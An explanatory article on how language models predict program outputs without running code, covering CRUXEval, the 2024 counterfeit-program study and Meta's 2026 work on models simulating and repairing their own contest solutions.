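# Predicting what code will output instead of running it, and how far a model can check its own programs this way

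## How predicted outputs are used to choose between programs

Output prediction means stating what a program will print or return for a given input without running it. Programmers do this in their heads when they read code. A large language model can attempt it too, by reading the program and the input and writing down the output it expects. The prediction may be wrong, but it requires only the text of the program and the input. Researchers have therefore tried using predictions instead of real runs, mainly to choose among several programs that a model has written for the same task.

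A model that answers the same request several times writes several different programs, and often only some of them work, so there is a need to choose between them. Most research on choosing between these *candidate programs* uses problems from programming contests, where correctness is sharply defined. A contest problem describes a task and gives a few example inputs with the outputs they should produce. These examples, usually one to four of them, are the *public tests*. The organisers hold back a larger set, the *private tests*, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every one. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, assembled a widely used collection of such problems called CodeContests. A problem in its final test portion has on average 1.7 public tests and about 200 private ones, most of which the team generated by altering existing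 inputs.

Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a pass@10 of 97% on it. A high pass@10 is of little use to someone who may submit only one program and cannot tell which of the ten is correct. *Best-of-k selection* means submitting the candidate that scores highest under some rule. Its success rate can never exceed pass@k, and how close it comes depends on the rule.

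Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested ways of choosing between programs on 100 contest problems. The model GLM-5 solved 66 of them in one attempt. When it wrote three programs per problem, at least one was correct for 88 problems. Running the three on the public tests and submitting the best one solved 87. Asking GLM-5 to read the three and pick one solved 55, mostly because it often failed to return a usable choice.

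### Real runs and what they cost

Running the candidates is the older practice. AlphaCode, built by Li and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, wrote up to a million candidates per problem, ran them on the public tests and discarded every program that failed one, which removed about 99% of them. On roughly a tenth of the problems no candidate passed, while on many others thousands did, far more than the team's limit of ten submissions. A second model therefore wrote additional inputs, and the system ran the remaining programs on those and grouped the ones with identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs agree with one another while incorrect ones fail in different ways. The best version solved 34.2% of the problems in the validation set. When the team submitted ten candidates at random with no filter, generating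 more candidates did not raise the solve rate.

Running contest programs on their public tests takes little time. Yang and colleagues made 3,959 such runs in 838 seconds, with four processes working in parallel. Because a program written by a model may loop forever, fill the memory or damage files, they made every run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no network, no permission to write to the disk and a limit on memory. A real run can also give a misleading result. Claude Opus 5.5 first scored 93 out of 100 on the same problems because the test machine lacked numpy, a common library for numerical work. With numpy installed, the same programs scored 99.

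Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-World* that a contest program needs little more than an interpreter, whereas a project with many files needs particular versions of other software installed before any test can start. The usual solution is Docker, which packs a program with everything it depends on into an isolated container. Sun and colleagues describe these containers as brittle to build, because each project has its own installation procedure, and as a burden to store and distribute in large numbers.

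The installation can be hard. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a bare Linux machine and the code behind 51 published research papers, some of it more than ten years old, and asked them to get one experiment from each paper running. The best model succeeded on 51.0% of the papers and the weakest on 7.8%, although the researchers had confirmed with their own scripts that all 51 could be set up. Ordinary code repositories are easier. The specialised tool in *SetupX* (2026) set up 92% of a collection of 100, and the general coding agent Claude Code was 19 percentage points behind. The weaker systems failed partly because compilers, build tools and native libraries were missing.

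*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons to avoid running code: some code is incomplete and cannot run, and some takes very long to run. A single run in MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, can last nine hours, and best-of-k selection multiplies that by the number of candidates.

Contest problems are a slightly odd place to study output prediction, since a real run takes a fraction of a second and prediction is least needed there. But anyone can check predictions against the real outputs thousands of times, and most of the careful measurements come from these problems.

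### CRUXEval, the standard test of output prediction

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, built the benchmark that most later work on output prediction refers to. It consists of 800 Python functions between 3 and 13 lines long, each with one input and the output that the function really returns. A model sees the function and the input and must give the exact output. (A companion task runs the other way: given the output, find any input that produces it.)

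To generate the functions, the researchers gave Code Llama 34B the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked it to write a function using that operation and to supply five inputs for it. This produced about 102,000 functions. The researchers then removed those that a good programmer could not work out mentally in a minute or so, including functions that use decimal arithmetic, import other code, depend on chance, run for more than two seconds or end in an unhandled error. The 800 functions are a random sample of the rest.

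The benchmark's programs are simple but not trivial. One strips every trailing "a" from a string and then every trailing "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the first step does nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the order of the steps made no difference. Across the benchmark, GPT-4 gave the right output 63% of the time when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

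The leading models now get nearly perfect scores on the benchmark. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) measured 99% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the 684 functions for which they could also construct ten altered inputs. Longer computations remain harder. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) extends the task to contest programs and textbook algorithms. The strongest model tested gave the right final output in 93.0% of cases when the input led to a short run, and in 77.0% when a different input made the same program run longer.

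A high CRUXEval score is incomplete evidence that a model's predictions can be trusted for choosing between programs, because the benchmark only tests whether the model can predict a function's actual output. Its functions have no intended task, so none of them can be incorrect. Choosing between programs also involves an *expected* output, the one the task calls for, and problems arise when a model confuses it with the actual output.

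### The selection rule

Maimon and colleagues state the rule in its plainest form. It has four steps.

1. Give the model one candidate program and the input of one public test, and have it predict the output. The expected output is not part of what the model sees.
2. Compare the prediction with the expected output of that test. If they are equal, the candidate has a *predicted pass*.
3. Do the same for every public test and count the predicted passes. The count is the candidate's score.
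4. Submit the candidate with the highest score. If several share the highest score, pick one of them at random.

In symbols, with s for a candidate, in_t and out_t for the input and expected output of test t, and M(s, in_t) for the output that the model predicts, the rule submits the candidate with the largest value of

score(s) = Σ_t 1[M(s, in_t) = out_t],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and as 0 otherwise.

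*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) divides methods for ranking programs into those that run the candidates and those that use a trained model to score them without running them, typically by directly estimating how likely each is to be correct. Output prediction combines features of both. No program is run, but the score is still a count of matching outputs, and the model is never asked whether a program is correct. Any prediction in doubt can be checked by running the program once.

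Replacing the predicted output M(s, in_t) with the program's real output, and changing nothing else, gives ordinary selection by public tests. The difference in final accuracy between the two versions is the *simulation gap*. Maimon and colleagues found that this gap was fairly small for models they had trained to predict outputs. They trained these models on plain English explanations that another model had written from *execution traces*, which record the lines a program executes and the values of its variables at each step.

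### A worked example

Suppose the task is to count the even numbers in a list. There are two public tests: the list [1, 2, 4] should give 2, and the empty list [] should give 0. A model has written three candidates. (In Python, `x % 2` is the remainder when x is divided by two, and `xs[0]` is the first element of the list `xs`.)

```python
# Candidate A
def count_even(xs):
    return len([x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0])

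# Candidate B
def count_even(xs):
    return len([x for x in xs if x % 2 == 1])

# Candidate C
def count_even(xs):
    n = 1 if xs[0] % 2 == 0 else 0
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            n = n + 1
    return n
```

Candidate A is correct. Candidate B counts odd numbers. Candidate C looks at the first element separately and then goes through the rest, so it works on any non-empty list but crashes in its first line on an empty one.

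Suppose a model predicts all six outputs and gets five right. Its one mistake is on candidate C with the empty list, where it predicts 0 because the list contains no even numbers.

| Candidate | Real output for [1, 2, 4] | Real output for [] | Real score | Predicted outputs | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| B (counts odd numbers) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
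| C (crashes on the empty list) | 2 | crash | 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 |

Running the programs would have put A, the correct program, alone at the top. Five of the six predictions are right, but the one error ties A with C, so choosing between them at random submits a broken program half the time.

The mistake is natural because zero is the correct answer to the task, but C crashes on the empty list instead of returning it. A trace would have shown the crash at `xs[0]`, before any counting starts. CRUXEval could not have revealed this kind of mistake, since its filters removed every function that ends in an unhandled error. When Spiess and colleagues put such cases back in, GPT-5.2 failed to predict most of the crashes.

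### Which errors do harm

A predictor can be wrong about a candidate that passes a test or about one that fails it, and the consequences differ.

If the program passes, its real output equals the expected output, so any wrong prediction will fail to match. This is a *false rejection*, a predicted failure for a program that passes when run. In the example, predicting 1 for candidate A on [1, 2, 4] would cut its score from 2 to 1. If the other predictions were all correct, the three candidates would tie and A would win only a third of the time. Still, a false rejection often doesn't lead to a wrong submission. If the model wrote four correct programs and the predictor misjudges one, the other three keep their full scores and the submission is still correct.

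When a program fails the test, a wrong prediction of its output changes the verdict only if the prediction happens to equal the expected output. Candidate B returns 1 on [1, 2, 4], where the expected output is 2. A model that predicts 3 has misread the program but still correctly rejects it, because 3 doesn't match 2 either. A model that predicts 2 makes a *false acceptance*, which is a predicted pass for a program that fails the test when run.

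On some tasks, a wrong prediction can easily match the expected output by chance. If a program must print either YES or NO, and a failing program prints NO where YES is expected, the only wrong prediction in the required format is YES, which makes the program appear correct. Matching a list of forty numbers by chance is close to impossible, but a language model's errors are not random. A model that has learned what a program is for may predict what the program should return, as in the case of the empty list, and that kind of error matches the expected output however long it is. Maimon and colleagues cite earlier findings that models miss flaws in code they wrote themselves, which would make such errors more likely.

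A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Take a single test, and let

- q be the share of candidates that really pass it,
- a the share of those passing candidates for which the model predicts a pass, and
- b the share of the failing candidates for which the model predicts a pass.

Among all candidates, a fraction qa are predicted passes that are real, and a fraction (1 − q)b are false acceptances. The share of predicted passes that are real is therefore

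qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

If half of 1,000 candidates pass (q = 0.5) and a = 0.85, the model recognises 425 of the 500 good programs. If b = 0.05, it also accepts 25 bad ones, so 425 of its 450 predicted passes (94%) are correct. If b = 0.4, it accepts 200 bad ones, and the share drops to 425 of 625 (68%). With b still at 0.4, recognising every good program (a = 1) would raise the share only to 71%.

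These two predictors can have the same average accuracy. Suppose each gives the right output for 85% of the passing programs and 60% of the 500 failing ones, or 72.5% overall. Each is then wrong about 200 failing programs. The first predictor's wrong answers are scattered, and only 25 of them match the expected output, while all 200 of the second's do. The first predictor's approvals are therefore reliable enough to act on, but about a third of the second's are mistaken. A benchmark that reports only the percentage of correct predictions does not show this difference. Judging how reliable a predicted pass is requires b, measured on the kind of wrong programs that will actually be among the candidates.

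The formula also shows that predicted passes are less reliable on hard problems, where few candidates are correct. If only one candidate in ten passes, 65% of the better predictor's predicted passes are real, and 19% of the other's. AlphaCode's candidates passed the public tests less than 1% of the time. At q = 0.01, even the better predictor would be right about only 15% of the programs it approved, because wrongly accepted programs would outnumber the few good ones. Filtering by prediction therefore needs a pool in which a fair share of the programs already work, whereas filtering by real runs can handle a million weak candidates.

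### What a real pass is worth

Even a perfect predictor only reproduces the results of the few public tests. A fourth candidate in the example could count the numbers greater than 1. It would pass both tests, returning 2 for [1, 2, 4] and 0 for the empty list, but it would give the wrong answer for [3]. *AdverMCTS* (2026) calls such programs "pseudo-correct" and notes that ties on the public tests are common because there are so few tests.

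Li and colleagues measured how often wrong programs pass tests by luck. They took 50 problems from each of several collections that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and read one accepted program for each problem by hand. In HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 30% of the accepted programs were wrong. In APPS, a larger set that includes contest problems, 60% were wrong. In their own collection the figure was 62%, but it fell to 4% after they added generated tests and dropped poorly covered problems. These programs had passed all the available tests, many more than the one to four that are public. The figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the model had up to a million attempts per problem in the contest collection, and with that many attempts some wrong program is likely to pass a weak set of tests.

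Selection works much better with stronger models and only a few candidates. Yang and colleagues examined 498 sets of up to three candidates each, written by five models from 2025 and 2026. Real runs of the public tests left a tie for first place in 465 sets. All the leading programs were correct in 426 of these ties, some were correct in 13, and none were correct in 26. In those 26, perfect output prediction would have given the same scores as the real runs, so a wrong program would still have been submitted. Overall, the public tests led to a correct submission in 453 of the 457 sets that contained a correct program.

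## The 2024 study of wrong programs that models read as correct

A wrong program looks correct to a model that predicts what the program should return instead of what it does return. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear evidence that language models often make this mistake. The models tested date from 2023, and newer ones do far better on similar tests, so the percentages are now mostly out of date. This kind of error is still the one to look for in any system that selects programs by predicted output.

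### Counterfeit programs

Gu and colleagues define a *counterfeit* as a wrong program that a model is fairly likely to write and that passes some weak check of correctness. The definition is meant to leave out programs that crash or return nonsense, since almost any check will catch those. One of their examples should report whether any two strings in a list have the same length, but it compares each string with itself, so it returns True for every non-empty list.

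To collect counterfeits, the researchers used open models from three families: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. The models wrote 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval and in a set of 130 interview problems from the website LeetCode. They wrote another 50 for each problem in ODEX, a collection of 479 short tasks that draw on many Python libraries. Each collection had its own weak check:

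- In HumanEval, a wrong program had to pass at least 10% of the tests in EvalPlus, a larger test suite for the same problems.
- In LeetCode, it had to receive the verdict "Wrong Answer", which leaves out programs that crashed or ran out of time.
- In ODEX, it had to be valid Python and shorter than 500 characters.

These are low bars, and the researchers admit that a person could easily spot many of the counterfeits.

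They then built 12 sets of programs, each from one collection and one model, with five correct programs and five counterfeits for every problem. The sets contain between 360 and 1,190 programs. Half of each set is correct, so a model would score 50% by guessing or by approving everything. A problem needed at least five programs of each kind, so the sets leave out problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

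### Judging whether a program is correct

In the first test, a model read the task description and one program, reasoned step by step, and judged whether the program was correct. For ODEX, it also saw the task's tests. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time on HumanEval and ODEX, and GPT-4 about 80%. On LeetCode, the three weaker models scored between 50% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 75%.

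The table below gives counts from the paper's appendix, which show the direction of the errors. CodeLlama 7B wrote the HumanEval programs and DeepSeek-Coder 33B wrote the others.

| Judge | Counterfeits accepted: HumanEval | LeetCode | ODEX | Correct programs rejected: HumanEval | LeetCode | ODEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 54% | 98% | 68% | 32% | 1% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 70% | 77% | 64% | 6% | 13% | 8% |
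| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 92% | 57% | 10% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 19% | 16% | 12% | 13% | 34% | 30% |

The three weaker judges approved most programs. On LeetCode, CodeLlama 34B approved 228 of the 230 correct programs and 226 of the 230 counterfeits, so its approval was almost no evidence that a program was correct. GPT-4 did not lean toward approval, and on LeetCode and ODEX most of its errors were rejections of correct programs.

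GPT-4 sometimes accepted a counterfeit even after finding its bug. One program should pick out the words in a sentence that contain a given number of consonants, but it recognises only lowercase consonants and so miscounts "Mary". GPT-4 pointed this out but still judged the program correct because the input was presumably all lowercase, even though one of the examples in the task description contains "Mary".

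### Predicting what a wrong program returns

Predicting an output should leave less room for such excuses than giving a verdict, because the model must give a specific value. In the second test, the researchers deleted the task description and gave the model only the program and an input from the problem's tests and examples. They excluded cases with long runs or complicated arithmetic. They told the model to give the real output even if the function was incorrect. The sample questions for the open models included a function named `add_one` that adds 2, so the right answer for an input of 17 was 19.

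One counterfeit in the paper has the job of sorting the elements at even positions in a list (counting from 0) and leaving the others where they are. The version below behaves identically but has clearer variable names and an explicit loop:

```python
def sort_even(items):
    at_even = sorted(items[0::2])
    at_odd = items[1::2]
    result = []
    for pair in zip(at_even, at_odd):
        result.extend(pair)
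    return result
```

The first line of the function takes the elements at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on and sorts them, and the second takes the ones in between. The loop uses `zip`, which pairs up the elements of two lists and stops when the shorter list runs out.

The task description gives two examples. For [5, 6, 3, 4], the answer should be [3, 6, 5, 4]. The program sorts [5, 3] into [3, 5], pairs it with [6, 4], and returns the right list. For [1, 2, 3], the answer should be [1, 2, 3]. The even positions hold [1, 3] and the odd position holds [2], so `zip` makes one pair, (1, 2), and drops the 3, and the program wrongly returns [1, 2].

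GPT-4 worked through the second input line by line. It got both lists right and wrote that `zip` would stop at the end of the shorter one. Its final answer was [1, 2, 3].

If these two examples served as public tests and GPT-4 predicted the other output correctly, the program would tie with a correct one.

A single error like this could be an accident. In a different function, GPT-4 stopped dividing 27 by 3 one step too early and ended with 3, which is what a correct program would return. In a third case, GPT-4 left repeated elements out of a list, and the researchers say they can't tell whether the intended output influenced it. So the argument depends on how often such errors produce exactly the intended output.

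A counterfeit passes some tests and fails others, so Gu and colleagues sorted the predictions into three groups: correct programs, counterfeits on tests they pass, and counterfeits on tests they fail. Models did much worse on the third group than on the other two. Untidy or unusual code is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second group also consists of counterfeits. The main difference between the two counterfeit groups is that on a failed test, the program's real output differs from the intended output.

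On those failed tests, models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted the output a correct program would give, in some sets more often than they predicted the wrong program's actual output. GPT-4 did this much less often, but still in a sizable number of cases. The paper shows these shares only in a bar chart, without exact values.

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related error. They took 112 common list functions written by GPT-4o, such as searching and sorting, and changed one operator, keyword or number in each so that it returned something different. DeepSeek-Coder 33B, one of the models from the 2024 study, predicted 92% of the original functions' outputs correctly. For the altered functions, it predicted the correct output 37% of the time and the original function's output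 54% of the time.

In the same experiment, Yang and colleagues also assembled list functions at random, with no recognisable purpose and names like `f1`, and altered them in the same way. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got more than half of the altered outputs wrong, but only 8% of its answers matched what the original function would have returned. The model seems to predict the intended behaviour instead of the actual behaviour mainly when a program resembles a familiar one. This fits the design of the 2024 study, which removed the task descriptions but kept function names such as `sort_even` and, in some programs, comments explaining the code's purpose. HumanEval had also been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of the right answers.

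### Why this error produces false acceptances

If a program fails a test but the model predicts the intended output, that is by definition a false acceptance. Most other wrong predictions still lead the model to reject the program. The quantity *b* in the earlier formula is therefore the share of failed tests on which the model predicts the intended output.

The habit also makes a model look better at predicting output than it is. On correct programs, and on tests that a counterfeit passes, the intended output is the real output, so a model can predict it by guessing the code's purpose and skipping the details. A model that ignored the code and always gave the intended output would be 100% accurate on correct programs. But it would also accept every candidate program, so choosing by its predictions would be no better than choosing at random.

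In the 2025 experiment, DeepSeek-Coder 33B predicted a pass for 92% of the candidates that passed a test and 54% of those that failed. At those rates, if half of the candidates pass, only about 63% of its predicted passes would be correct.

### Repair without feedback

In the third test, Gu and colleagues told the model that a counterfeit failed some hidden tests, without saying which ones, and asked it to explain the bug and fix it. They compared this with writing a new program from scratch, a sensible baseline because a model could "repair" a program just by starting again. Each model generated 50 repairs for every counterfeit.

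Writing a new program usually worked better than repairing a counterfeit. DeepSeek-Coder 33B repaired 19% of its own LeetCode counterfeits on average, while its fresh attempts at the same problems succeeded 49% of the time. Repair beat a fresh attempt on only 5 of those 46 problems. On HumanEval, it did so on 14 of 82 problems for CodeLlama 34B and 35 of 81 for DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the best result. Seeing the faulty program seems to have biased the models towards it, even though they were asked to fix it.

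### Whose counterfeits, and on which problems

The study found no sign that models are worse at spotting mistakes in their own programs than in other models' programs. DeepSeek-Coder 33B predicted 66% of outputs correctly on its own HumanEval programs, and between 60% and 68% on those written by four other models. CodeLlama 34B did slightly better on its own programs than on any other model's. These figures combine correct programs and counterfeits, but the models' judgments of correctness showed the same pattern. Counterfeits from stronger models were also no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

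So a model's failure to notice flaws in its own code may have little to do with having written it. Having a different model of similar ability check the code would probably not have helped much either.

The researchers grouped problems by how often a model solved them, and found almost no relation between that rate and how well the model told correct programs from counterfeits. Models were only modestly better at output prediction and repair on the easier problems. A model could write a correct solution most of the time and still approve a wrong one. This is a drawback for best-of-k selection, which can help only when a model solves a problem some of the time.

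### What it leaves open about later models

The study provides little evidence about models that reason at length before answering. In the output test, the open models answered directly because step-by-step reasoning had not helped them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out their steps, but the researchers could afford to test them on only a few of the sets. All the counterfeits came from open models, so the study did not test whether GPT-4 could spot the errors in its own wrong programs.

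On the altered list functions, models trained to reason rarely make the error of giving the original function's output. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which had no such training but wrote out its steps, made this error 16% of the time. The reasoning models QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all released in early 2025, made it 3.0%, 0.6% and 0.0% of the time.

Later models rejected correct programs more often than they accepted buggy ones, though this bias has since shrunk. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models, including GPT-4o, that judged programs without running tests. On average, the models accepted 11.5% of the buggy programs and rejected 41.9% of those labelled correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six models from 2026 and checked the labels. These models accepted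 only 1.0% of the buggy programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of those rejected contained real bugs, and with corrected labels the figure was 3.7%.

These are large improvements, but the wrong programs were not counterfeits. Yang and colleagues changed a single symbol in working code, and Farrag used programs with planted defects. A counterfeit is a mistake that a model made while trying to solve the problem, and its names, comments and structure may all point to the intended answer. Gu and colleagues warned in 2024 that they did not know how their counterfeits compared with artificially inserted bugs. Best-of-k selection has to deal with the model's own mistakes. Maimon and colleagues used such mistakes in 2026 when they found that models trained on execution traces could simulate their own code.

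## Meta's 2026 study of a model that simulates its own solutions

Maimon and colleagues at Meta gave two models special training in following a program step by step, which the models in the counterfeit study had not had. They then tested whether the two models could check their own solutions to contest problems. The larger was CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters that Meta had already trained on execution traces before releasing it in 2025. The smaller was Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

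The problems came from CodeContests, which the team calls DMC, and from LCB-IO, which comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent contest problems.

### Learning from explained traces

The first phase of training used the plain English explanations of execution traces. Another language model wrote them from the code and traces of Python functions, giving the values at each step and then the function's output.

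In its instructions to this second model, the team tried to prevent the error that Gu and colleagues had found. It warned the model that the code could have bugs and might not do what its names suggest. It also told the model to follow the trace even where the function was wrong, and not to suggest fixes.

Each account ends with a specific output, which the team could compare automatically with the real one. The steps leading to the output are harder to check. One published example describes a function that looks for the largest sum of consecutive elements in [1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]. The function keeps a running total, which is 1 at every position. The account gives the right totals and output, but it also includes a false remark that the total had been growing by 1 each time.

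A model trained on such accounts may learn their mistakes along with the correct steps. *ExecVerify* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers about the intermediate steps as well as the final output. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as 32-billion-parameter models on tests of code reasoning.

### Rewarding exact outputs

Maimon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded only the final output. In this second phase, the model reads a program and an input, reasons at length and states the output. It receives a reward of +1 if the output is exactly right and −1 otherwise, with no partial credit. Training still requires real execution to provide the correct output for comparison.

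Most of the improvement in output prediction came from reinforcement learning. On a test built from DMC, CWM predicted 38.4% of outputs correctly after training on the explanations alone and 89.2% after reinforcement learning. The released version of CWM, which had been through Meta's later stages of training, scored 68.9%.

The explanations did have some benefit by themselves. The team trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with them and another on an ordinary mix of data, using the same amount of computing power for each. On CRUXEval's companion task, which asks for an input that produces a given output, the explanations raised the score from 46.9% to 50.5%, and from 36.1% to 44.5% for a version with 3 billion parameters. Scores on general coding and mathematics tests barely changed.

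The team trained some copies of each model only to predict outputs. It trained others on a mix of solving contest problems and predicting outputs, with prediction making up 15% of the questions. CWM trained steadily for 10,000 updates on 192 high-end graphics processors. Qwen fell into repetitive loops or collapsed when trained for longer, so the team stopped its training after 4,000 updates and kept the version that had scored best by then.

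### How well the models predict their own programs

The table gives the share of outputs that each model predicted correctly, in a single attempt, for the models' own solutions.

| Model | Training | DMC | LCB-IO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | As released | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| CWM | Solving and prediction | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| CWM | Prediction only | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Solving and prediction | 68.4% | 76.5% |
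| Qwen2.5-7B | Prediction only | 74.6% | 80.1% |

The released CWM predicts 94% of outputs correctly on CRUXEval but 57.7% on DMC, which gives an idea of how much harder contest programs are than short functions. Training closed most of that gap. Models trained to do both jobs predicted outputs less accurately on DMC than the specialists did, by 4.8 points for CWM and 6.2 points for Qwen.

Maimon and colleagues contrast these results with those of the 2024 study and conclude that models can reliably simulate their own code. "Reliably" seems a little strong, since the jointly trained CWM gets one output in five wrong. If its errors were independent, it would predict both outputs correctly for only 64% of programs with two public tests.

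### Choosing among twenty solutions

In the selection experiment, a model wrote 20 candidate programs per problem and predicted each one's output on each public test five times. Repeating the prediction reduces the effect of a single error. The candidate with the most predicted passes became the submission.

Checking contest programs this way takes much more compute than running them. With about 1.7 public tests per problem, the full procedure requires about 170 predictions, each with its own long chain of reasoning, while real execution would require 34 short runs.

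Maimon and colleagues compared selection by predicted output with three other results:

- the success rate of a single ordinary attempt
- the success rate when the submission is the candidate with the shortest response, a rule that needs no checking at all
- the success rate when the public tests really run and everything else stays the same.

Choosing a solution by its predicted outputs beat both making a single attempt and choosing the shortest response. The team reports a gain over a single attempt of 2 to 8 percentage points, but also describes it as up to 5.5 points, which contradicts the top of that range. It is safest to say that the gain is a few points and varies with the model and the set of problems.

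Actually running the code worked better still, by a small margin for CWM and a larger one for Qwen. The researchers suggest that a model may need to be larger or stronger to learn both to solve problems and to predict outputs well. In support of this, the gap between simulated and real runs shrank when one copy of Qwen specialised in solving problems and another in predicting outputs. Some of the small model's difficulty therefore came from having to do both.

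#### When the tests are new to the model

Contest problems include their public tests in the description, so a model can try to satisfy them while it writes. The candidates had therefore already benefited from the tests, which may explain why the gain from 20 attempts was only a few points.

The models didn't make full use of that information. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from Alibaba without the team's training, wrote programs for DMC that passed the public tests only 56.3% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one program passed them on 79.0% of the problems. Even CWM, which was trained on contest problems and was given the right answers to the public tests, submitted programs that failed at least one of those tests 26.6% of the time.

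To see what happens when the tests contain new information, the team trained and evaluated a version of CWM on problem descriptions that left out the tests. Its solutions were notably worse, but selecting among them by their predicted output on the hidden tests recovered much of the loss. This suggests that predictions are most useful on tests that weren't used to write the program, and the researchers recommend more work on generating such tests.

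#### Checking another model's programs

The specialist version of CWM also checked programs written by Qwen3-32B. It predicted 86.1% of their outputs correctly in one attempt, and 91.4% correctly at least once in five attempts. Selecting programs by these predictions worked almost as well as selecting them by actually running them. The results were similar for programs written by the smaller Qwen3-4B and by a version of CWM trained only to solve problems.

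The models are about as accurate on Qwen3-32B's programs as on their own solutions, which agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that who wrote the program makes little difference. One model trained for prediction could therefore check the work of several others without those others needing new training.

### Repairing a program with predicted feedback

Selection only helps if one of the candidates is good. Maimon and colleagues therefore also let the model revise its work. The procedure adapts *RLEF*, a method that trains models to improve their programs using the results of real runs. Here the model supplies the results itself:

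1. The model writes a program for the problem.
2. It predicts what the program will output on the public tests.
3. It compares the predicted output with the expected output and decides whether to submit the program or write a new version.
4. A new version goes back to step 2. The model can write up to ten programs in all, and on average it used 3.33 turns.

The model makes the decision in step 3 itself, so it can submit a program whose predicted output is wrong or rewrite one whose predicted output is right. It also receives only the final output from step 2, not the reasoning behind the prediction. That reasoning could help locate a bug, but the team had trouble keeping training stable when it tried including it.

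#### An example with a Backspace key

One of the published runs concerns a typing problem. A person goes through a string *s* letter by letter, and for each letter either types it or presses Backspace instead. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the line, or does nothing if the line is empty. The program must decide whether the person can end up with a given string *t*.

For instance, "ababa" can become "ba" if the person presses Backspace three times on the empty line and then types the last two letters.

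CWM's first program kept a set of all the texts that could be on the line. For each letter `c` of *s*, it updated the set in this way:

```python
for state in current_states:
    new_states.add(state + c)        # type the letter
    if len(state) > 0:
        new_states.add(state[:-1])   # press Backspace
```

The condition in the third line is a mistake because it rules out pressing Backspace when the text is empty. Every step then makes the text exactly one letter longer or shorter. After the five steps for "ababa", the text can only have an odd number of letters, so the program wrongly answers NO for "ba".

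The public test contains four pairs of strings, and the expected answers are YES, NO, NO and YES. When run, the program prints one line for each pair, and all four lines are NO. CWM also predicted only NO, but it predicted more than four lines.

The predicted output is wrong and would have earned −1 in training, but it still leads to the correct verdict that the program fails, because the predicted and real outputs both differ from the expected one. The model also followed the code rather than its purpose, noting in its reasoning that Backspace was not available on an empty line. If it had predicted what the program was supposed to print, its prediction would have matched the expected output exactly.

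CWM identified the missing case from the mismatch and removed the condition. It then predicted that the new version would output YES, NO, NO, YES, and submitted that version.

A model can thus reach a correct verdict through partly wrong reasoning. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models had to say whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule of the language it broke. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly rejected a five-line program that takes a remainder after division by zero, but cited an unrelated rule.

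The repaired typing program has another weakness that the short public test could not reveal. It stores every possible text on the line, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of *s*. On a long string of varied letters, the program would run out of time or memory, though Maimon and colleagues present the run as a success.

#### What the repair loop gained

The next table compares two versions of CWM. One was trained only to solve problems and submits its first program. The other was trained to use the repair loop and appears twice, once with its own predictions as feedback and once with real outputs.

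| Feedback | DMC: passes public tests | DMC: correct | LCB-IO: passes public tests | LCB-IO: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 60.8% | 82.9% | 61.0% |
| Predicted outputs | 82.5% | 63.2% | 87.1% | 62.3% |
| Real outputs | 86.1% | 65.3% | 88.5% | 63.8% |

On both sets of problems, predicted feedback improved results about half as much as real feedback did. The gap was smaller when the model could make ten submissions per problem. On DMC, at least one of the ten was correct for 80.2% of problems with predicted feedback and 80.6% with real feedback, compared with 76.0% without the loop.

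The model trained for the loop scored 2.4 points higher on DMC than the model trained only to solve problems. It got 57.8% of its first drafts right, 3 points less than the other model, and revision then added 5.4 points. The loop was therefore more useful than the 2.4-point gain suggests, but learning to use it seems to have made the first drafts slightly worse.

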